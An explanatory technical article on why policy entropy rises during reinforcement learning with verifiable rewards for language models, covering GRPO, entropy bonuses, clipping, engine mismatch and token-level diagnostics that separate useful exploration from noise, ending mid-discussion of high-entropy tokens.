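# Telling useful exploration from noise when policy entropy rises in long reinforcement-learning runs

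## What policy entropy measures and why a rise can mean two things

Policy entropy measures how random a language model's choices are during reinforcement learning. The model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then drawing one. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action. During training, the model writes answers, receives scores for them, and is updated to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers plot policy entropy next to the score because it takes little compute to measure and shows how much the model still varies its attempts.

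Average policy entropy sometimes rises during a long run. The model may have started trying other ways to solve its problems, which the training needs. Or it may be giving more probability to tokens that make no sense in context, in which case the run may be about to fail. An engineer would want to leave the first kind of rise alone and stop the second, but the average alone doesn't distinguish them.

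### Training with verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the response, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running generated code against tests. Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In classical reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is typically zero until the response ends (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). A response of several thousand tokens therefore gets a single reward, and the algorithm has to infer which tokens helped from the rewards of many responses.

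Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came in with the DeepSeekMath model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of complete responses, or rollouts, and the program scores each one. A rollout's advantage is its reward measured against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight rollouts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, and the update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO runs often sample far more responses per prompt than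 older methods did, because an advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others for the same prompt. If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the step.

GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token. It takes the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one and clips it, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that pushing further in the rewarded direction gains nothing. Some teams add an entropy bonus to the objective as well:

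objective = expected reward + λ × policy entropy

The coefficient λ sets how much reward the policy receives per unit of entropy; 0.01 is a common value. The bonus rewards any kind of randomness, including probability placed on unwanted tokens.

### Token entropy and policy entropy

At position t of a rollout the policy gives a probability p(v) to each token v in the vocabulary. The token entropy at that position is

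Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. A policy that is certain of the next token has an entropy of 0. An even choice between two tokens gives ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The upper limit is ln V, where V is the size of the vocabulary, and the policy reaches it only when every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens the limit is 11.9 nats; for the 128,000 or so that Yang and colleagues give for Meta's Llama-3 it is 11.8.

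Policy entropy is the mean of the token entropies over all N positions of the sampled rollouts:

H = (1/N) Σₜ Hₜ

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, average entropy over all tokens pooled together. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, average within each response and then across responses, which gives a short response the same weight as a long one. If one rollout has 100 tokens at 0.1 nats and another has 900 tokens at 0.5 nats, the pooled mean is 0.46 nats and the mean of the two response means is 0.30. A pooled curve can rise just because the more random responses have grown longer, so anyone comparing two runs should check that both average the same way.

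In practice, policy entropy is near the bottom of its range. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, its mean policy entropy began at about 0.25 nats, roughly 2% of the maximum. Entropy varies considerably between tokens, and is higher for those that plan the next move or connect two steps than for those that carry out a step.

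Policy entropy depends only on the probabilities of the possible next tokens, so it doesn't measure whether those tokens are useful or meaningless. Swapping the probability of "therefore" with that of a stray fragment of Cyrillic would leave the entropy unchanged.

### Why entropy usually falls, and how people push it up

Without intervention, policy entropy tends to fall. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Ganqu Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms, and entropy dropped in every case. In the first 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual performance gain. In Xu and colleagues' GRPO run, entropy dropped sharply within the first fifty steps and soon settled near zero.

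Part of this fall reflects learning, since a model that has found the right step should assign it a high probability. Hao and colleagues describe two ways that entropy collapse, a fall so deep that rollouts become nearly identical, limits further learning. First, the policy stops finding solutions that it does not already favour. Second, similar rollouts tend to receive similar rewards, so the advantages differ little and training stalls.

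One remedy is to loosen the clipping. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual upper bound of 1.2 lets a token at probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012 in one update, while a token at 0.9 is not constrained because its limit, 1.08, is above 1. The paper's change, Clip-Higher, raises the upper bound to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, so that unlikely tokens have more room to grow. Entropy recovered with this change, and the score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 36 to 38, one step in a series of changes that took it from 30 to 50. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, also uses Clip-Higher and finds that it helps to retain entropy.

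The entropy bonus is more sensitive to its coefficient. In *SCOPE-RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried three values of the coefficient λ on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged the results over seven mathematics benchmarks. Plain GRPO scored 51.60. Adding the bonus gave 51.71 at λ = 0.01, a difference too small to mean much, 51.10 at 0.03 and 47.23 at 0.05. They also built a controller that holds entropy near a chosen target. Its best average was 54.84 at a target of 0.50 nats, compared with 53.00 at 0.25 and 53.13 at 1.00. Some extra entropy helped and more of it helped less, but a gap of a point or two on one base model is weak evidence for choosing 0.50 elsewhere. Overshoot is common enough in practice that *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide to training on small budgets, lists "entropy collapses, then explodes" among its standard symptoms.

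### Two readings of a rise

Engineers who raise entropy on purpose need to know whether the rise they get is the kind they wanted. In Yu and colleagues' runs, a slow upward drift in entropy went with better performance, but they associate excessively high entropy with gibberish and repetition. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a simple entropy bonus often set off an entropy explosion, an uncontrolled rise in which the model wrote disordered and incoherent text.

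The level of policy entropy is a poor guide to performance, so a threshold would not reliably separate useful exploration from noise. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two clipping settings that left policy entropy at 0.539 and 0.016 nats, a factor of 34 apart. Average scores on benchmarks from the training domain were nearly identical, at 43.96 and 43.90. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) concludes that higher global entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for better results from this kind of training.

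A workable definition should depend on how the added randomness affects learning. A rise in entropy is exploration if it adds distinct attempts that earn different rewards, so that the policy can learn from the difference, and noise if the added variation is unrelated to solving the task.

Other papers use success to distinguish useful entropy from noise. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) associates productive entropy with successful rollouts and noisy entropy with failed ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) proposes "effective entropy", which measures how widely the policy spreads probability over solutions that the checker has verified. This measure rightly gives no credit for producing many different wrong answers. But there are no verified solutions for prompts the model has never solved, and exploration matters most on those prompts. A sensible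 attempt by a new method is useful even when it fails, provided that other attempts on the same prompt sometimes succeed and the policy can learn from the contrast.

*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses a test closer to the definition above. It pairs each method with plain GRPO and counts how often the method "rescues" a group whose advantages were all zero by restoring a difference in reward. Noise can also raise this count. If stray tokens spoil one rollout in a group that would otherwise have been all correct, the rewards differ again, but not because of exploration. The paper also reports that two of its methods consistently produced fewer malformed and incorrect rollouts than GRPO, which makes its evidence more persuasive.

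### Two policies with the same entropy

A small calculation shows how completely the average can hide the difference. Policy A is certain of its next token at three positions in four. At the fourth it chooses evenly between two sensible tokens, such as the openings of an algebraic and a geometric argument. Its policy entropy is

¼ × ln 2 = 0.173 nats.

Policy B has one clear favourite at every position and gives it 99% of the probability. It spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the whole vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so that each token receives 0.01/152,064, or about 7 in 100 million. (The favourite gets its tiny share as well, which makes no visible difference.) Its entropy at every position, and so on average, is

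−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln(0.01/152,064) = 0.010 + 0.165 = 0.175 nats.

Nearly all of that entropy comes from the 1%. Stray draws that happen once in a hundred tokens add as much entropy as a real choice at every fourth token, because they are spread over so many possible tokens.

The two policies would be indistinguishable on a chart of average entropy. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, A faces about 250 forks and writes a sensible token whichever option it takes. B writes about ten random tokens in a response of the same length. The chance that B writes none is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004, so almost every long response contains at least one. Summing the entropy over the response instead of averaging it doesn't distinguish the policies either, since the totals are 173 nats for A and 175 for B.

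Policy entropy does not measure whether the policy can learn from the variation through its reward. Suppose policy A generates sixteen rollouts for one prompt, and eight take each branch at the first fork. If six of the eight on the first branch reach the right answer and two of the eight on the second do, half the group is correct, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one −1. The token that opens the first branch then gets a net advantage of +4 and the token that opens the second gets −4, so the update moves probability towards the better method.

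Sixteen rollouts from B contain about 160 stray tokens, and the chance that any two rollouts have the same stray token in the same place is below one in ten thousand. This leaves effectively no repeated choices whose rewards can be compared. Rewards may still differ within the group because some stray tokens ruin a solution and others don't, but the policy can learn at most to produce fewer stray tokens. It learns even this crudely, because training also penalizes every sound token in a ruined rollout.

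Benchmark scores may not reveal that B is noisy either. Yu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both evaluate with a top-p setting of 0.7, which restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens that together hold at least 70% of the probability. B's most likely token holds 99% by itself, so B would produce clean text under that setting, while A would keep both branches of every fork. However, A's token entropies are either 0 or 0.693 nats and B's are all 0.175 nats, so statistics on individual positions can tell the two apart.

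Policy A avoids debris, but that alone does not make its variation exploration. If its two tokens are "so" and "thus", choosing between them changes only the wording, and the variation is harmless noise by the definition above. Yang and colleagues raise this problem with most current methods of encouraging exploration. These methods act on single tokens, and a model can produce many variations of a solution that all follow the same high-level strategy.

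## Why entropy rises during a run

Policies A and B reached the same entropy for unrelated reasons. In a real run, average entropy can also rise because training rewards an unusual but correct step, the entropy bonus is too large, wrong answers are penalized heavily, or the prompts change while the policy stays the same. Each cause has different side effects, so an engineer who knows the causes can look for those effects in the logs.

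### The covariance identity

A language model gives each token a raw score, its logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If a training step changes the logit of token v by a small amount Δz(v), the token entropy at that position changes by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p(v), Δz(v)) = −Σᵥ p(v) (ln p(v) + H) Δz(v)

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* used this identity to explain entropy collapse. Entropy falls when a step raises the logits of tokens the policy already favours, and rises when it raises the logits of unlikely ones. The sign switches at a probability of e^(−H).

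If a policy opens a solution with algebra 90% of the time and with geometry 10% of the time, its entropy at that choice is 0.325 nats. A small increase in an option's logit then raises entropy if the option's probability is below about 0.72, and lowers it if the probability is above that. Raising the geometry logit by 0.1 therefore increases the entropy to 0.345 nats, while raising the algebra logit by the same amount reduces it to 0.306.

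During training, the advantages determine which logits move. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives the formula for an idealised update, the natural policy gradient, with the advantage in place of Δz. Under this update, entropy falls when log-probability and advantage are positively correlated and rises when they are negatively correlated. Hao and colleagues sort the cases by how likely the token was and whether the response was correct.

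| Token | In a correct response | In a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Entropy falls as the policy settles on what works | Entropy rises as a confident error loses probability |
| Unlikely | Entropy rises as a rare success gains probability | Entropy falls as a rare failure loses probability |

If geometry solves the problem and algebra doesn't, training raises entropy for a good reason, and the rise should end by itself. Continued reward raises the probability of choosing geometry to one half, where entropy peaks at 0.693 nats, and then beyond it, where entropy falls. Thousands of such choices overlap in a real run, so the average entropy may never show this rise and fall, but the entropy of individual choices should.

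Penalising a likely token is less certain to help, because lowering one logit in a softmax raises every other token's probability in proportion to its current value. If a sensible alternative holds most of the remaining probability, it gains the most. Policy B's remaining 1% is scattered over the whole vocabulary, so every penalty on its most likely token raises the probability of stray tokens.

Two tests of the covariance account gave very different results because they used different inputs. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* applied the covariance formula to the actual logit changes between neighbouring checkpoints and got the direction of the entropy change right in 95.5% of transitions, excluding failed ones. Entropy falls through most of a typical run, though, so always guessing "down" might also score well. Hao and colleagues tested an estimate based on advantages instead, and its correlation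 with the measured entropy change never exceeded 0.05 on three Qwen models. Their own formula, which also accounts for clipping and for the entropy at each position, reached 0.39 to 0.42. The covariance formula is therefore more useful for explaining a rise that has already happened than for predicting one from the rewards.

### Prompts, temperature and length

Average entropy can rise without any change in the policy if the mix of prompts changes. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that training on mathematics lowered entropy on all prompts, but lowered it more on prompts from the training domain. A batch with more prompts from other domains will therefore have a higher average. For example, if entropy averages 0.1 nats on prompts from the training domain and 0.4 on others, increasing the others' share of tokens from zero to a fifth raises the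 average from 0.1 to 0.16, an increase of 60%.

Harder prompts have a similar effect because they produce more failures. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six training objectives, and all twelve final policies had higher token entropy in their failed responses than in their successful ones. When the comparison used only questions with enough responses of both kinds, the confidence interval still excluded equality in ten of the twelve. If successes average 0.2 nats and failures 0.3, raising the failure rate from 30% to 60% raises the overall average from 0.23 to 0.26.

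Sampling temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher temperature flattens the distribution. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 turns the 90/10 choice above into roughly 86/14. If the logging code computes entropy after the division, the logged entropy of that choice rises from 0.325 to 0.402 nats. Code that uses the undivided logits avoids this direct effect, but hotter sampling still leads the policy into less familiar text, where its next choice is likely to be less certain.

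Raising the limit on response length can also lift the pooled average, if the more random responses grow the most.

A change in data or settings usually makes measured entropy jump at the step where the change occurs. Measuring entropy on the same prompts with the same settings removes the jump, and averaging within each response before averaging across responses removes most of the effect of response length. These checks take little effort, so it makes sense to do them before looking for causes inside the policy.

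### How an entropy bonus feeds the tail

An entropy bonus acts on the whole vocabulary, almost all of which is unsuitable at any given position. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of the bonus's pressure falls on tokens with almost no probability. The entropy gradient has a factor of 1 + ln p(v) for each token v, and the magnitude of this factor grows without limit as p(v) approaches zero. Proposition 1 in the paper sums the factors over these low-probability tokens.

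Probabilities sum to 1, so at most 1/δ tokens can have a probability of δ or more. At least V − 1/δ tokens in a vocabulary of size V must then lie below δ, and for small δ each of them has a factor of at least |1 + ln δ| in size. This gives

total tail pressure ≥ (V − 1/δ) × |1 + ln δ|

With a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens and δ = 0.0001, at least 142,064 tokens are in the tail. Each has a factor of at least 8.2, so the factors add up to at least about 1.17 million. Real distributions are far more lopsided than the bound requires. In Qwen2.5-7B, fewer than five tokens typically have a probability above one in a million.

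When an objective sums entropy over the response, as Hu and colleagues' does, the total bonus also grows with the response's length because it applies at every position. An 8,000-token solution accumulates eighty times the tail pressure of a 100-token one. Dividing by the length removes this growth, but each position still has the same enormous tail.

Hu and colleagues add that their total measures pressure in probability space, while the actual update also depends on the optimiser and on how the network's parameters produce the probabilities. This matters because, in terms of logits, the pull on a token is −p(v)(ln p(v) + H), and the factor p(v) means that the bonus hardly moves any single tail token directly. Instead, it lowers the favourite's logit, and the tail gains probability as a result. For policy B, with 1% of its probability in the tail, one unit step along this gradient enlarges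 the tail by about 16%, compared with about 2% if the tail held 0.1%. A leak should therefore start slowly and speed up as it grows. Logits in a real network don't move independently, so these figures are only a guide to the shape of the curve.

Experiments with strong bonuses show sudden failure. In Hu and colleagues' run with a coefficient of 0.05, the policy drifted to the uniform distribution. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot on Qwen2.5-Math-7B that preceded the design of its method, SIREN. Entropy exploded at step 40 with a coefficient of 0.005, but not with 0.001.

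Jiang and colleagues then gave the failed checkpoint a problem from the 2024 AIME and compared its output with the original model's. For the first token, the original put nearly all its probability on a few meaningful options, while the failed checkpoint's distribution was close to uniform, with meaningless tokens ranked near the top. The original had high entropy at only a few positions, often at words such as "To", "Once" and "Then" that set the direction of the argument. The failed checkpoint had high entropy almost everywhere. They suggest a chain reaction in which one odd token makes the next choice less certain. The difference between the models is clear, though the comparison is qualitative and uses only a handful of examples.

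These coefficients do not carry over between codebases. The SCOPE-RL experiments used the same base model and showed no harm at 0.01, twice the value that broke Jiang and colleagues' run. The papers differ in their training algorithms and data, and sometimes in whether they sum entropy over a response or average it.

A longer response is also more likely to contain a stray token like policy B's. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a response of T tokens contains none as (1 − ε)^T, where ε is the probability of a stray token at each position. For ε = 0.0001, this chance is 95% at 512 tokens and 44% at 8,192.

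They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by changing the maximum response length. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 put accuracy 30.0% below ordinary training at a limit of 32 tokens and 64.1% below at 512. Ordinary training scored 64.12% at 512 tokens, so if the differences are percentage points, the entropy bonus left almost no correct answers. A coefficient of 0.0001 helped at 32 tokens but not at 512. On the MATH benchmark, mild bonuses helped at 512 tokens, but every coefficient hurt at 4,096 or more.

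The results fit the survival argument, but the formula is too pessimistic because it assumes a model never recovers from an invalid token, when sometimes it does. A longer limit also gives the entropy bonus more positions to act on during training, which could cause other problems.

A coefficient that is safe at the start may not stay safe. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, trained a model with GRPO and a constant coefficient. Entropy was stable at first, then fluctuated drastically after step 200 while performance levelled off. Shen also derives a bound on how far a policy trained with the bonus can fall short of the best one. The part of the bound that comes from the bonus itself is

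λ × (T ln V − ln N)

where T is the maximum response length and N the number of optimal responses. The bonus can therefore cost more when responses are long and good ones are scarce. The bound is too loose to predict an actual loss: with λ = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the first term contributes 11.9, although the most a policy can lose on a pass-or-fail task is 1. A simulation with 100,000 possible actions supports the direction of the effect. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but gave no gain when only a few were.

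Shen's method, AEnt, computes the entropy bonus over only the most likely tokens and adjusts the coefficient as entropy changes. SIREN and TRE also limit the bonus to plausible tokens. Most versions use the nucleus, which is the smallest set of tokens that holds a given share of the probability. If entropy is rising because probability is leaking to unlikely tokens, it should rise at nearly every position, and the leak should accelerate once it starts and hurt long responses more than short ones.

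### Clipping and penalties on wrong answers

Entropy can also climb steeply without any bonus. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the DAPO recipe, including Clip-Higher. Entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it stayed high and volatile, and the score stopped improving.

Clip-Higher contributes to rising entropy by letting unlikely tokens in correct responses gain more probability. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events early in a GRPO run and confirmed that most involved unlikely tokens. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, increasing the number of policy updates per batch from one to two or four made entropy rise faster under Clip-Higher and fall faster under ordinary clipping. More updates can therefore steepen an existing trend without changing its cause.

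But when Wu and colleagues split their run's entropy curve by the sign of the advantage, they found that most of the growth came from responses with negative advantages, while those with positive advantages stayed comparatively stable. The clipping bound was not the main problem, since raising the upper bound from 1.20 to 1.26 increased the AIME 2024 score from 32.29 to 40.63 but did not remove the late plateau.

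Their explanation starts with the group mean that GRPO and DAPO subtract from each reward. If one response in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. Most tokens in those seven responses have a high probability under the policy, and penalising likely tokens raises entropy. Hao and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Entropy stayed high in a policy trained only on wrong responses and collapsed quickly in one trained only on correct responses.

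Wu and colleagues replaced the mean baseline with a quantile. At their setting of 0.4, the baseline is 0 for prompts that the policy solves at most 60% of the time, so training reinforces correct responses without penalising wrong ones. For prompts it solves more often, the baseline is 1, so training only penalises wrong responses. About 80% of responses then had an advantage of zero. Entropy stabilised and pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct, kept improving. Changing the baseline removed both the spike and the plateau, which is better evidence for the cause than the split curve alone.

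The rise in entropy in the original run was useful for a while. Pass@1 climbed sharply during the spike, and the high-entropy positions held varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often mark a change of direction. By step 80, usage had begun to concentrate on "so" and "let", and it remained concentrated there at step 200. Wu and colleagues read this as a shift from real alternatives to rigid templates. A count of nonsense tokens would have missed the problem, since "so" and "let" are ordinary words. The problem was visible because entropy stayed high while the choice of words narrowed and the score flattened.

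### Recurring eruptions in agent training

Agents are models that call tools and respond to the results, often over many turns. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained agents on AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Entropy fell at first, then repeatedly shot up and subsided in a cycle that they divide into three phases.

During entropy descent, the agent learns the required format for its actions. The share of valid actions climbs quickly and then levels off, and the policy concentrates probability on valid trajectories (complete records of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results).

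During entropy eruption, penalties on wrong trajectories spill over onto correct ones. Correct and wrong trajectories have similar internal representations in the model, so an update that makes one less likely often makes the other less likely too. Li and colleagues call this gradient interference. They show that the group's average log-likelihood changes at a rate proportional to

Σⱼ Aⱼcⱼ

where Aⱼ is the advantage of trajectory j and cⱼ measures how closely its gradient aligns with those of the whole group. Take two correct trajectories with an advantage of +1 and an alignment of 1, and two wrong ones with an advantage of −1 and an alignment of 3. The sum is 2 − 6 = −4, so the average likelihood falls even though the advantages cancel out. Valid trajectories are the ones the policy considers likely by this stage. Pushing them down raises entropy, by the same covariance identity applied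 to whole trajectories.

During entropy subsidence, the flatter policy produces more varied trajectories. Their gradients interfere less, so correct trajectories regain probability. As the policy concentrates on them again, its trajectories become more alike, and the next eruption can begin.

Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 trajectories at different checkpoints to see what the extra entropy consisted of. They measured the fraction of sentences that repeated within a response and how often the WebShop agent selected product attributes that did not appear on the page. Both measures rose significantly during eruptions, across several models and two training algorithms.

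The damage often outlasted the eruption. If a trajectory with duplicated sentences still ends in the right purchase, it receives a reward, and training reinforces the duplication. The policy may therefore not have recovered even if entropy falls after an eruption. In the worst case, the reward of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters dropped to zero after an eruption on WebShop.

Li and colleagues also added a small training term, SEAL, that pushes the representations of correct and wrong trajectories apart. It reduced the eruptions, and the Llama model that had ended with a 0% success rate reached 79.69%. This supports the interference account, although teaching the model to recognise correct trajectories could also help for other reasons. Li and colleagues regard the recurring cycle as particular to agents. A single spike also occurred in Wu and colleagues' mathematics run, so the sign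 to look for is a repeated cycle in which the likelihood of valid trajectories falls just before or during each rise in entropy.

### Mismatch between the sampling and training engines

Most training systems use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute the updates. Both use the same weights, but their code and arithmetic differ, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO assumes that the responses came from the policy being updated, which is not quite true when these probabilities differ.

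*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains why small errors like these may not average out. Let ρ be the training engine's probability for a token divided by the sampling engine's. If we ignore clipping, the mismatch adds a term to the objective that is approximately the covariance between 1/ρ and each token's contribution to the objective. This term is zero if the errors are unrelated to the contributions. If they are related, training can increase the objective by strengthening the relation, and the mismatch grows too.

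Dong and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. To correct the objective, they reweighted tokens by a capped version of the ratio ρ. The mismatch then grew more slowly and validation scores improved. The mismatch still grew, though, so there must be other causes. Clipping may be one, since the mismatch grew faster in settings that clipped more tokens. *Beyond Precision* (2026) likewise finds that the mismatch depends on the values of the weights, and that smaller updates suppress it.

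The failure can be abrupt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe four GRPO runs in which Qwen3-14B-Base learned to reason with tools. Training was stable for a time, then the gradient norm (the size of the computed update) exploded and the model collapsed. Standard fixes did not help, and Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the mismatch.

Mismatch doesn't necessarily raise entropy. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, entropy declined more slowly with the correction, so the uncorrected run had lower entropy. Mismatch is a plausible explanation for a rise only if the spread of ρ is also growing, perhaps with spikes in the gradient norm. An engineer can check this by scoring the same sampled tokens in both engines.

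### Harmless variation that earns the bonus

Policy A could increase its entropy bonus without losing any reward by varying between "so" and "thus". For a single choice, the policy that maximises expected reward plus λ times the entropy of the choice gives each option a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the expected reward after taking that option. Two wordings with the same Q each get a probability of one half, so the entropy is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two options. If the success rates of two solution methods differ by five percentage points, the policy favours the better method by 148 to 1 at λ = 0.01, and the entropy is only 0.04 nats. The optimal policy will therefore vary its wording much more than its method, unless the methods are almost equally good.

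Wording also offers many more opportunities for entropy to rise than the choice of method does. A solution may have one real choice between two methods but dozens of places where a synonym or a different layout would do. Eight free choices between two synonyms add 5.5 nats of entropy to the response, while the choice of method adds at most 0.69. Entropy could also rise in the text after the answer. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, as in much of this work, the checker grades only the extracted final answer, so any text after it can vary freely unless it runs into a length limit or penalty. A policy might even gain entropy from text that no longer depends on the prompt.

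This argument has not been tested directly. Its closest support is also in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, which splits the entropy of correct, validly reasoned responses exactly into the entropy over solution strategies and the average entropy among responses that use the same strategy. A bonus on total entropy rewards both equally. But the paper does not estimate the entropy within a strategy, and none of the experiments above measures whether a bonus increases variation in synonyms, formatting or trailing text. If it did, average entropy would rise while the tokens stayed sensible, the score held steady and the number of distinct methods didn't increase.

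The argument also can't explain the explosions. At Jiang and colleagues' coefficient, a completely uniform policy would earn a bonus of 0.005 × 11.9, or about 0.06, and give up a reward of 1 for each correct answer. That would lower the overall objective, yet their policy moved most of the way there in 40 steps. Evidently, gradient updates don't have to raise entropy first where it loses the least reward. Many positions share the same weights, so an update that raises entropy where it does little harm may also raise it where it does more.

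## Checking which tokens carry the entropy

Training code computes the token entropy at every position before averaging, so an engineer can keep the whole distribution with little extra overhead. The distribution shows whether a rise in average entropy comes from a few positions where the policy has several options or from nearly all positions at once. Tail mass and the nucleus entropy gap show whether probability shifted to plausible tokens or to the rest of the vocabulary.

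### Percentiles of token entropy

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B as it answered AIME problems at a temperature of 1.0. Just over half of the token positions had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672 nats, which is close to the entropy of an even choice between two tokens, so few positions were near the average.

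The same statistics separate policies A and B, whose averages are almost equal.

| Statistic | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy (nats) | 0.173 | 0.175 |
| Median | 0 | 0.175 |
| 95th percentile | 0.693 | 0.175 |
| Share of positions below 0.01 | 75% | 0% |
| Share of positions above 0.672 | 25% | 0% |

A has the lopsided distribution that Wang and colleagues measured in a working model. B is flat, because its leak is the same everywhere.

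The lower half of the entropy distribution is very sensitive to small leaks of probability across the vocabulary. Suppose a policy starts with Wang and colleagues' distribution and moves 0.1% of its probability at every position evenly onto the whole vocabulary. A position that had almost no entropy now has about 0.02 nats. The average also rises by about 0.02, which is easy to overlook because the average was already at least 0.134 (a fifth of the positions at 0.672 or more). But the share of positions below 0.01 falls from one half to zero. Real leaks are unlikely to be this even, so the share would not fall all the way to zero.

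If a policy is spreading probability over more tokens at positions where it already had a choice, the upper percentiles of entropy should rise while the median stays the same. Plotting the share of positions above a fixed threshold also helps, because it shows whether such choices have become more or less common. A sensible threshold would come from the policy at the start of the run, since 0.672 is only the 80th percentile for one model on one set of problems.

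Wang and colleagues also tracked the entropy distribution through 1,360 steps of DAPO training on Qwen3-14B-Base. They generated responses with the final model and scored the same text with earlier checkpoints, which rules out changes in prompts or response length as an explanation. The base and final models shared 86.67% of their highest-entropy positions (the top 20%), compared with the 20% expected by chance. Entropy tended to rise most at positions where it started high, and it barely changed where it started low. These results come from one training recipe on one model family, but they give an example of how entropy rises when training is working.

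### Do high-entropy tokens mark decisions?

To find which tokens have the highest entropy, Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times. Words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "however", "because" and "suppose", had the highest averages. Word endings and pieces of code or formulas had the lowest. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because the reasoning can branch there.

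The 100-occurrence cutoff is unsuitable for finding noise, because it would leave Policy B's stray tokens off the word list. Policy B would write about 10,000 stray tokens in a million but spread them over 152,064 possibilities, so hardly any would appear even twice.

Two experiments support the idea of forks. In the first, Wang and colleagues changed the sampling temperature either only at positions with entropy above 0.672 nats or only at the rest. Raising it at the high-entropy positions gave much better AIME scores than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could produce nonsense. Lowering it did more harm at the high-entropy positions than at the others.

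In the second, they trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 66.59 to 70.69 for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 53.71 to 54.23 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on the other 80% lowered the average markedly. Softmax partly explains these results. A token that already has a probability of 0.999 contributes almost no gradient when the policy samples it, so it is unsurprising that dropping such tokens did little harm. The gain on the larger model needs another explanation.

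Verma found a similar concentration when comparing a base model with its checkpoint after 200 steps. Over 2,048 positions in mathematical text, the 10% with the highest entropy accounted for 70.3% of the total change in the model's predictions, and the top half accounted for 99.8%. The same caution applies, because a given change in logits moves probabilities less where the model is nearly certain.

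Later work often finds the same kinds of words. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports high entropy at "since", "therefore" and "thus", although it notes that some low-entropy tokens are overconfident mistakes. In *DLER*, a recipe for training models to reason more briefly, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) looked at the tokens that ordinary clipping excludes from the update. These made up about 1% of all tokens, and many were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively". Those that hit the upper bound had low probability and high entropy. When Liu and colleagues raised that bound, entropy fell at first and then rose. Their complete recipe, which includes the higher bound, cut response length by over 70% without losing accuracy, so the rise in entropy accompanied useful training.

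The strongest disagreement comes from *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They compared the highest-entropy 1% of sampled tokens with the lowest-probability 1% at the first training step of Qwen3-14B-Base. The high-entropy group consisted mostly of items like "sqrt", "times" and line breaks, while words like "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" appeared in the low-probability group.

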